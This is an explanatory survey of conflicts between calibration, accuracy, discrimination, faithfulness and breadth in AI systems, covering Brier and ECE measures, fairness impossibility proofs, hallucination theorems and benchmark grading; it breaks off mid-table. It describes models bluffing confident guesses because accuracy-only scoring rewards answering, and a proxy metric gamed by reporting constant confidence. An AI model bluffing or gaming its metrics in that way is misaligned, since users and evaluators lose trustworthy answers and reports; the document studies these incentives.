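# Conflicts between calibration, accuracy, faithfulness and other desirable properties of AI systems

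## What does each property measure, and when do two of them conflict?

People judge an AI system by how often its answers are correct, but they may also want its stated confidence to match how often it is right, or its explanations to describe how it reached an answer. Each property has its own measures, and improving one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Some of the measures long predate today's AI. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950, and Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split that score into parts with separate meanings. Researchers now apply both the score and Murphy's method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can attach a confidence to each answer.

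Some conflicts between these properties follow from mathematics, so a better model won't remove them. Others result from how developers trained a model, or appear only once people use it. Telling these kinds of conflict apart requires exact definitions, because everyday words such as "reliable" cover several of the properties.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. To measure it, a tester needs questions with known answers and a rule for deciding whether a reply matches. If a system is 80% accurate, a user can expect about one answer in five to be wrong but can't tell from the accuracy which ones.

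Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers that a model gives at 80%, 80% should be correct. The confidence can be a number that the model writes next to its answer, or one that researchers compute from the probabilities inside the model or from how often repeated attempts agree. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts N answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

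ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, aₖ is the share of them that are correct, and cₖ is their average confidence. The best possible ECE is zero. *MSQA* (2026) tests models on factual questions from many languages and cultures. The strongest model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an ECE of 0.39. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their confidence was above 90%.

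ECE is easy to interpret, but its value depends on the number of groups, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out. A very accurate model can also get a low ECE by giving the same high confidence to every answer. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always gives 99% confidence has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence doesn't help identify which 3% of answers to check. More generally, *CALIBER* (2026) and Wang, Luo and colleagues' *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both note that any model that always gives its own average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero.

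Such a model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. Forecasters also call this resolution. The common measure for language models is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models that discriminate well but are poorly calibrated, with a high ECE.

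AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidence scores, so a model that gives 51% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one gets a perfect 1.0. The statistician David Hand objected in 2009 that comparing models by AUROC is unsound because it weighs errors differently for different models. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) prove a more general version of that objection for the closely related Gini index and recommend using the terms of Murphy's decomposition instead.

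### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

The outcome zᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model gives q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero only when q equals p. A score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability is called a proper scoring rule, and developers can use one as a training reward. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, a criticism that *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats.

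Murphy's decomposition splits the Brier score into three terms, where a is the model's overall accuracy:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms by replacing each stated confidence with the share of answers that were right at that confidence, then recomputing the Brier score. The calibration error is how much the score improves. Resolution is how much better these corrected confidences score than always stating the average accuracy, and uncertainty is the Brier score of that constant guess.

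The terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when all the forecasts in each group have the same confidence value. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that wider groups add two more terms, and that leaving these out overstated the Brier score of their sea temperature forecasts by up to 25%. The uncertainty term also needs care. A weather forecaster can't affect how often it rains, but when a model gives its confidence in its own answers, the event being predicted is "this answer is right", so the term changes with the model's accuracy. The Brier score of a model's confidence is also no substitute for its accuracy. For example, a model that is right on 20% of questions and always gives 20% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.16, the same as a model that is right on 80% and always gives 80%.

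### An example with ten questions

Three models answer the same ten questions and give a confidence level for each answer. Model A gets eight right and always gives 80%. Model B also gets eight right, but gives 95% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Model C gets five right and always gives 50%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
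| Calibration error (squared) | 0 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.034 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Model B has a gap of 0.05 on eight answers and 0.40 on the other two. Its ECE is the average gap, 0.12, and its Brier score is the average squared gap, (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.40²) / 10 = 0.034.

Model B has the worst calibration error of the three models but is the most useful. Suppose a user accepts every answer above some confidence and checks the rest by hand. With a cut-off of 60%, Model B's user checks two answers, finds both errors and ends up with ten right answers. Model A's user accepts all ten answers, including two errors, and with a cut-off of 90% would have to check all ten. At no cut-off does B's user do worse than A's or C's. Statisticians call this forecast dominance. Delong and Wüthrich note that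 the condition for it is very rarely met between well-calibrated predictors, so which model is better mostly depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Under the criterion in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its Brier score is below its uncertainty term, so its resolution must exceed its calibration error. B meets this criterion by a wide margin. A and C have Brier scores equal to their uncertainty terms, so they are no more useful than knowing their average accuracy.

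B's fault is also easier to fix. Li and Steyvers (2025) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often correct calibration after training by rescaling the confidence values, while improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. Mapping B's 95% to 100% and its 40% to 0% would reduce its Brier score on these ten questions to zero. No rescaling helps A, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

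*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution measures how far the groups differ but ignores the direction. AUROC takes direction into account. If Model B were reversed, so that it gave 40% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones, its resolution would still be 0.16, but its AUROC would drop from 1.0 to 0 and its Brier score would rise to 0.47.

### Decisions, beliefs and explanations

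All the measures so far require only a model and an answer key. Decision quality measures how well people or programs make choices using the system's output, so it also requires a decision-maker. A program may decide whether to pass an answer on or abstain (decline to answer). For people, researchers usually run experiments and count correct final choices, though they can also weight mistakes by how serious they are.

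Li and Steyvers asked 110 people to judge which of four colours had the most dots in a three-second animation. The participants answered, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise. Before the advice, they were right 55% of the time. An assistant with 66% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5 raised this to 67%, and one with the same accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99 raised it to 78%. An assistant with only 55% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99 also raised it to 78%. The participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 rounds, so they had an unusually good chance to learn how well the assistant's confidence predicted whether it was right. In theory, a higher AUROC doesn't help someone who can only guess, because that person should always follow the AI, whatever its confidence.

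Persuasiveness is how far the output moves people's beliefs or choices, whether or not it is right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured it by asking people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to that group, and AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The same team also measured real charitable donations, and AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

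In the standard definitions, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. If a model flags a medical scan because of a hospital's stamp in the corner, an explanation that points to a shadow on the lung is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that points to the stamp is faithful, but no doctor would find it a good reason for the diagnosis. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility and persuasiveness as the same thing, but they are worth separating, since a reader can find an explanation convincing without changing a choice because of it.

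Researchers measure plausibility by collecting human ratings or checking how well an explanation agrees with one that a person wrote. Faithfulness to the model's decision process is harder to measure, because nobody can observe that process directly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the existing tests as proxies for faithfulness. One such test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's confidence in its answer falls. Sun treats usefulness to the reader as a further property, meaning how well people make decisions when they are shown an explanation.

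### Two ways of training a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores reflect whatever sways raters, including tone and length. Developers can also train a reward model to predict something other than raters' preferences. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to build one that predicts how far a reply would shift a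 person's opinion, then used it to choose among at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 points.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. The model makes several attempts at a question with a known answer, such as a mathematics problem, and a program gives 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to the others. A common algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the algorithm makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely. The reward does not depend on the model's confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and that abstaining gets the same 0 as an error.

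### The Pareto front

Among four of Li and Steyvers's AI assistants, three have 66% accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89, and the fourth has 55% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99. Nobody would choose either of the assistants with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.76, since the one at 0.89 is just as accurate and has a higher AUROC. Choosing between that assistant and the fourth means trading accuracy against AUROC. These two form the Pareto front, the set of options in which no property can improve without another getting worse.

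Li and Steyvers also tested a fifth assistant, with 66% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99. None of the other four beats it on either measure, so it is the only one on the front. The apparent trade-off arose because the first four did not include an assistant that did this well on both. A system below the front can improve on both properties at once, and evidence that one system is more accurate and another better calibrated does not show that anyone has to choose between accuracy and calibration.

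Which models are on the front also depends on the measures used. With accuracy and ECE, only Model A from the ten-question example is on the front, but with accuracy and Brier score, only Model B is. The choice of measure can also cause problems for a gate, which is a minimum standard on one property that applies regardless of the other scores. For example, a rule that ECE must stay below 0.05 would reject B and admit C.

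### Four sources of conflict

A model that is right on 60% of questions cannot be well calibrated and also sound sure of every answer, no matter how it is trained. If its confidence matches its accuracy within every group of answers, its average confidence must equal its overall accuracy, which is 60%. But a model can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated if it is always right and always gives 100% confidence.

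Other conflicts arise when training for one property worsens another. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with corrected confidence values. AUROC rose on mathematics but fell from 0.66 to 0.61 on general questions, even though ECE on those questions improved from 0.47 to 0.25. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and good confidence values removed this side effect of the fine-tuning, raising AUROC on the general questions to 0.71 and lowering ECE further, to 0.18.

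A proxy can also reward the wrong thing. If a developer's only target is a low ECE, the easiest way to improve Model B is to make it report 80% confidence in every answer. This lowers its ECE from 0.12 to 0, but it raises its Brier score from 0.034 to 0.16, and the user no longer gets a warning about the two wrong answers. Faithfulness is more vulnerable to this problem because every test of it is a proxy. When Sun and colleagues trained models to do well on one faithfulness test, the models did not consistently improve on other tests.

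Finally, people may respond to a system's output in ways that no measurement of the system alone would predict. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an image classifier that was 94% accurate, then worked without it. Some saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, and others saw recalibrated ones. Those who saw the original probabilities became better calibrated, with their calibration error, in Murphy's sense, falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Those who saw the recalibrated ones hardly changed. The experiment tested what people learned, so it doesn't show that the original probabilities are also best for decisions made with the AI present.

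A low correlation between two scores is not a trade-off. If calibration and accuracy were unrelated across a hundred models, a developer could try to improve one without expecting to worsen the other. A high correlation can hide a trade-off, because a third factor may raise both scores. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), plausibility and faithfulness rose together across a small sample of models, and larger models tended to produce better explanations. Sun compared types of explanation that highlight parts of the input and found a tension between one measure of faithfulness and agreement with human annotations. Both results can be true, because the first compares models of different sizes and the second compares ways of explaining a model's answers.

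## Which conflicts are mathematically unavoidable?

Some conflicts, such as the one between being well calibrated and always being certain, follow almost directly from the definitions. Others require a proof, and researchers have proved conflicts involving risk scores and the truth and variety of generated text. A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems not yet built. The practical questions are whether a given system meets those assumptions and what it would have to give up to avoid them.

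### Calibration and equal error rates

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained with one equation how both could be true.

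The equation uses four quantities for each group:

- the base rate p, the share of people who reoffend
- the true positive rate (TPR), the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags as high-risk
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags TPR × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

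FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in both:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
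| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in Group 2. The tool could raise Group 2's false positive rate to 0.20 by wrongly flagging another 120 people, but then only half of that group's flags would be right. It could instead lower Group 1's rate to 0.05 by flagging fewer people, but to keep the PPV at 0.8, it would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders instead of 20%.

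Among the 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal TPR, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica found a larger gap because the TPR also differed, and COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. Chouldechova also calculated that, with such a gap, if a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people in Group 1 who would not have reoffended serve 1.8 months more on average than their counterparts in Group 2.

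*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1, without any cut-off for "high-risk". It sets three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, and the average score must be the same in both groups among people who reoffend and among people who do not.

To prove this, let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of those who do not. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 had the same x and y, x would have to equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y. This is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

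The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Equal base rates don't guarantee that a score meets all three. When they are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score does meet all three, but such a score is of little use to a court. Chouldechova's yes-or-no version has a slightly wider exception, because a tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it misses many reoffenders.

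These results hold no matter who or what produces the scores, including a human judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so more data or a better algorithm helps only as it brings prediction close to perfect. Otherwise, designers have to give up one of the conditions. Moritz Hardt and colleagues, for instance, showed in 2016 how to equalise error rates without requiring calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to drop.

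The same arithmetic applies to a language model's confidence on different topics. Suppose a model is right on 80% of history questions and 50% of law questions, and its confidence is calibrated on each topic. If its confidence in right answers averages 90% on both topics, its confidence in wrong answers must average 40% on history and 10% on law. Low confidence is then a weaker sign of an error on history, even though the model is more accurate there.

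### Calibrated text and false statements

Calibration can also describe how often a model produces a statement, rather than its confidence in an answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) compares the probability that a model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in ordinary text. Suppose a model generates each of 1,000 statements with a probability of one in a million. It is calibrated on them if, together, they make up a thousandth of ordinary text. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, rewards this kind of calibration.

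Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated language model must hallucinate, meaning that it produces plausible but false statements. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch on a particular day. How often the model must hallucinate depends on how many of these facts appear exactly once in the training data.

The proof starts from a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If half of the observations in a large sample appear only once, about half of all new observations will be absent from the sample. For text, this means that about half of the facts in new documents will be absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore devote about half of its output to statements that are not in its training data. Almost all of these will be false,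 because the model can't tell from the training data which unseen statements are true, and false ones far outnumber true ones.

With at least 99% probability, the simplest version of the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

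Suppose a model trains on a million documents containing one fact each, 500,000 of the facts appear exactly once, and false statements outnumber facts by a million to one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 49% of its statements. With a miscalibration of 0.3, the minimum drops to 19%. If every fact appeared at least twice, the bound would be below zero, so it would not imply any hallucination.

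The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once. In this example, the model would repeat facts from the training data half the time and pick other statements at random the rest of the time. It would be useless as a chatbot, but its existence means that no proof could raise the minimum much without further assumptions.

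The theorem assumes that the training data are entirely true, that each document has at most one fact, that the model works without a prompt and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. Kalai and Vempala chose these favourable conditions to show that a model can hallucinate even when its data contain no errors, but they acknowledge that some features of real text could lower the minimum hallucination rate. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn its rules. It mostly doesn't apply to references to books and articles either, because most of them appear in many places. Invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, must therefore have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

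A model could avoid hallucinating in this setting by saying "I don't know" instead of making any statement that was absent from its training data. The theorem still holds for such a model, because ordinary text rarely contains such admissions and the model is therefore badly miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. In the example, its miscalibration would be at least about 0.5, enough to bring the minimum hallucination rate down to zero. Its stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated, if it gave 100% confidence to each answer and was always right. The theorem therefore establishes a conflict between truth and imitating the statistics of ordinary text, not between accuracy and calibrated confidence.

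Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since developers can change a model's behaviour after pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) likewise treats hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, whose calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, as evidence that later training reduces calibration. But OpenAI measured the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers, which doesn't directly test Kalai and Vempala's theorem.

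### Valid output and broad output

Users want a model to avoid errors and also to cover the full range of valid output, which theorists call breadth. A program that can only print "I am a language model" never outputs anything false, but it lacks breadth. Producing only a narrow part of the valid range is called mode collapse.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) model language generation as a game. They define a language as any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. An adversary picks one language from a list that both players know, then reveals its strings one by one in any order. After each string, the generator must produce a new one from the same language, and it gets no feedback on whether it succeeded. The generator wins if, after some point, it never makes another error.

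Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can win for every countable list of languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. This was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that, under the same rules, no algorithm can in general identify which language the adversary picked.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives an example that shows why generating is easier. The list of possible targets contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of all integers from i upward. A generator that always outputs a number larger than any it has seen never makes an error. But if the target is the set of all integers, the generator never produces any number below the smallest one it has seen.

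Now suppose the generator must produce the whole set. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. At some point the generator must settle on "0 and above", because that could be the target. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the generator settles on "−1 and above", then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is the set of all integers, but the generator never settles on it.

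Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm handles this uncertainty by moving to smaller and smaller candidate languages. Eventually these all lie inside the target, which guarantees valid output, but they can shrink to a negligible part of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every algorithm must lose coverage in this way.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for any list whose languages no algorithm can identify, no model in a large class can achieve both validity and breadth. The class includes models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The proof uses a strict definition of breadth, which requires the model to be able to produce every valid string that was not in its training data. If a model had both properties, the strings it could produce would match the unseen part of the target language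 exactly. An algorithm could then identify the target by checking which strings the model can produce, which Gold's result rules out.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. Kalavasis and colleagues then extended their own negative results to all generators in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*. They also showed that letting a generator miss any finite number of strings helps only slightly. Even a generator allowed these omissions can't succeed on the regular languages, a class of patterns far simpler than human language.

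A generator can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list if its training data includes labelled examples of both valid and invalid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback after pretraining. The support is limited because the theorem assumes an endless supply of correctly labelled examples, while real feedback is finite and raters make mistakes.

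The other way to avoid the conflict is to require less than full coverage. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measured coverage by putting the target's strings in a fixed order and taking the fraction of the first N that the generator ever produces, as N grows. It gave an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still covers at least an eighth of any target. Later that year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the guarantee to one half, the highest possible.

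The limit of one half comes from the players taking turns, not from uncertainty about the target. The adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the generator produces them, even if the generator knows the target from the start. If the generator produced nine strings per turn, the limit would be 90%. By this measure, guaranteeing eventual validity does not reduce breadth.

The conflict returns when the generator also has to be quick. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) counts a string only if the generator produces it before a deadline, with earlier deadlines for strings nearer the front of the order. For some lists of languages, no generator that eventually stops making errors can guarantee coverage above zero, however generous the deadlines. The adversary can reveal strings from a small language for so long that a cautious generator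 misses the deadlines for a larger one.

Allowing a few errors solves this problem. Ganju and colleagues showed that a generator can again cover half of the target if its error rate falls towards zero slowly enough and the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's position. For example, if the nth string is due by step n², the error rate has to fall more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. At the millionth step, 1/√t is one in a thousand.

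But allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied lists too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. For one such list, a generator can eventually stop making errors, but its guaranteed coverage is zero no matter how much error is allowed.

A model with good overall coverage might still almost never produce valid text on one topic. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore represent strings as points in space and require coverage in every sufficiently large region. If the points lie on a line, the best guarantee can be anywhere from zero to one half, depending on the list and the target, and a single generator achieves it for every possible target. In two or more dimensions, this is not always possible. A generator that does as well as possible on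 one target may have to do worse on another, so its designer must choose which targets to favour.

### How large is the conflict in a given system?

A proof that two properties conflict doesn't by itself show that the conflict matters in practice. For risk scores, the size of the conflict can be calculated from each group's base rate, p. If PPV and TPR are equal across two groups, the ratio of the groups' false positive rates equals the ratio of their values of p/(1 − p). With base rates of 51% and 50%, one false positive rate would be only 4% higher than the other, compared with 63% higher for the COMPAS base rates.

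Kalai and Vempala's bound also gives a number, but only if a developer can measure its terms. To find the share of facts seen once, the developer would have to decide which sentences in the training data express the same fact. Measuring miscalibration is harder still, because it depends on the total probability of all the ways a model could express each fact. Kalai and Vempala say that computing it is infeasible for many models.

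The results on validity and breadth are harder to relate to measurements, because most of them describe what happens in the limit of unlimited examples. Kalavasis and colleagues did prove that the chance of invalid output can fall exponentially as training examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the unknown distribution of the text. They also asked what the Pareto front looks like for a fixed list of languages, meaning how much of the target language a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate. The later work on density and deadlines answers versions of this question for the worst possible list and the least helpful order of examples. Real training text isn't arranged to mislead the model, so a real model could have much more validity and breadth than these results guarantee.

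## Why does rewarding correct answers make models overconfident?

A chatbot can avoid false statements by saying "I don't know", so bluffing is not mathematically inevitable. Yet chatbots still confidently state falsehoods, even after extensive post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes much of this to how developers score their models.

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Answering therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 1%. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores higher on average when the search finds nothing.

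Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 43% | 21% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate because it abstained, not because it knew less. Its extra guesses were right only about 9% of the time, and they raised its share of wrong answers to 76.7%.

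This scoring rewards answering but doesn't directly reward claiming to be certain. A model that guesses and adds "I'm probably wrong" gets the same score as one that makes the same guess and sounds sure. Answering too often and stating too much confidence are therefore separate faults. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers, is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence has no calibration error.

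### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, a right one still earns 1 and abstaining still earns 0. The average score for answering is then p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, a tester sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

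| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance | Average score for an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a threshold of t = 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. Giving t points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

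Exam boards have long used penalties for wrong answers, for example in India's engineering entrance exams and in earlier versions of the American SAT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also proposes stating the penalty in each question, which is a newer idea. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains scores best if the penalty is high, and one that usually guesses scores best if it is low. Stating the penalty allows a single model to score best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. The paper calls this ability behavioural calibration. Testers can measure it by comparing the model's rates of right and wrong answers at several penalty levels, without asking it for a numerical confidence.

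Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. The other three models lost accuracy too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

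When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is partly due to the design, because with no penalty the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

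Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how bad a mistake would be for them. A test that states the penalty for a wrong answer therefore shows whether a model can follow instructions about risk, but not how it behaves without them.

### How benchmarks grade uncertainty

In mid-2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Some less prominent tests do credit uncertainty. For example, the right answer to many questions in BBQ, a social bias benchmark, is that nobody can tell.

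Grading has since begun to change. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question, even though a mistake about a lift's maximum load matters more than one about an acronym.

*AA-Omniscience*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the same scoring on 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In September 2026 the company included it among the ten tests behind its main ranking of models, so wrong answers now affect that ranking. The company's version of the legal benchmark Harvey LAB gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages fabrication, but an agent that admits it can't do the task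 still earns nothing. Some newer benchmarks also keep pass-or-fail grading. FrontierCode, for instance, grades a coding agent on whether a project's maintainers would merge its change.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so accuracy minus the net score gives the percentage of wrong answers. The table shows this percentage for the leading models in three sets of results from 2026. Where Artificial Analysis listed only the top three models by accuracy, the other models' accuracy can be no higher than the third-placed model's.

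| Results | Most accurate model | Its wrong answers | Model with the highest net score | Its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 (57% right) | about 37% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) | at most about 23% |
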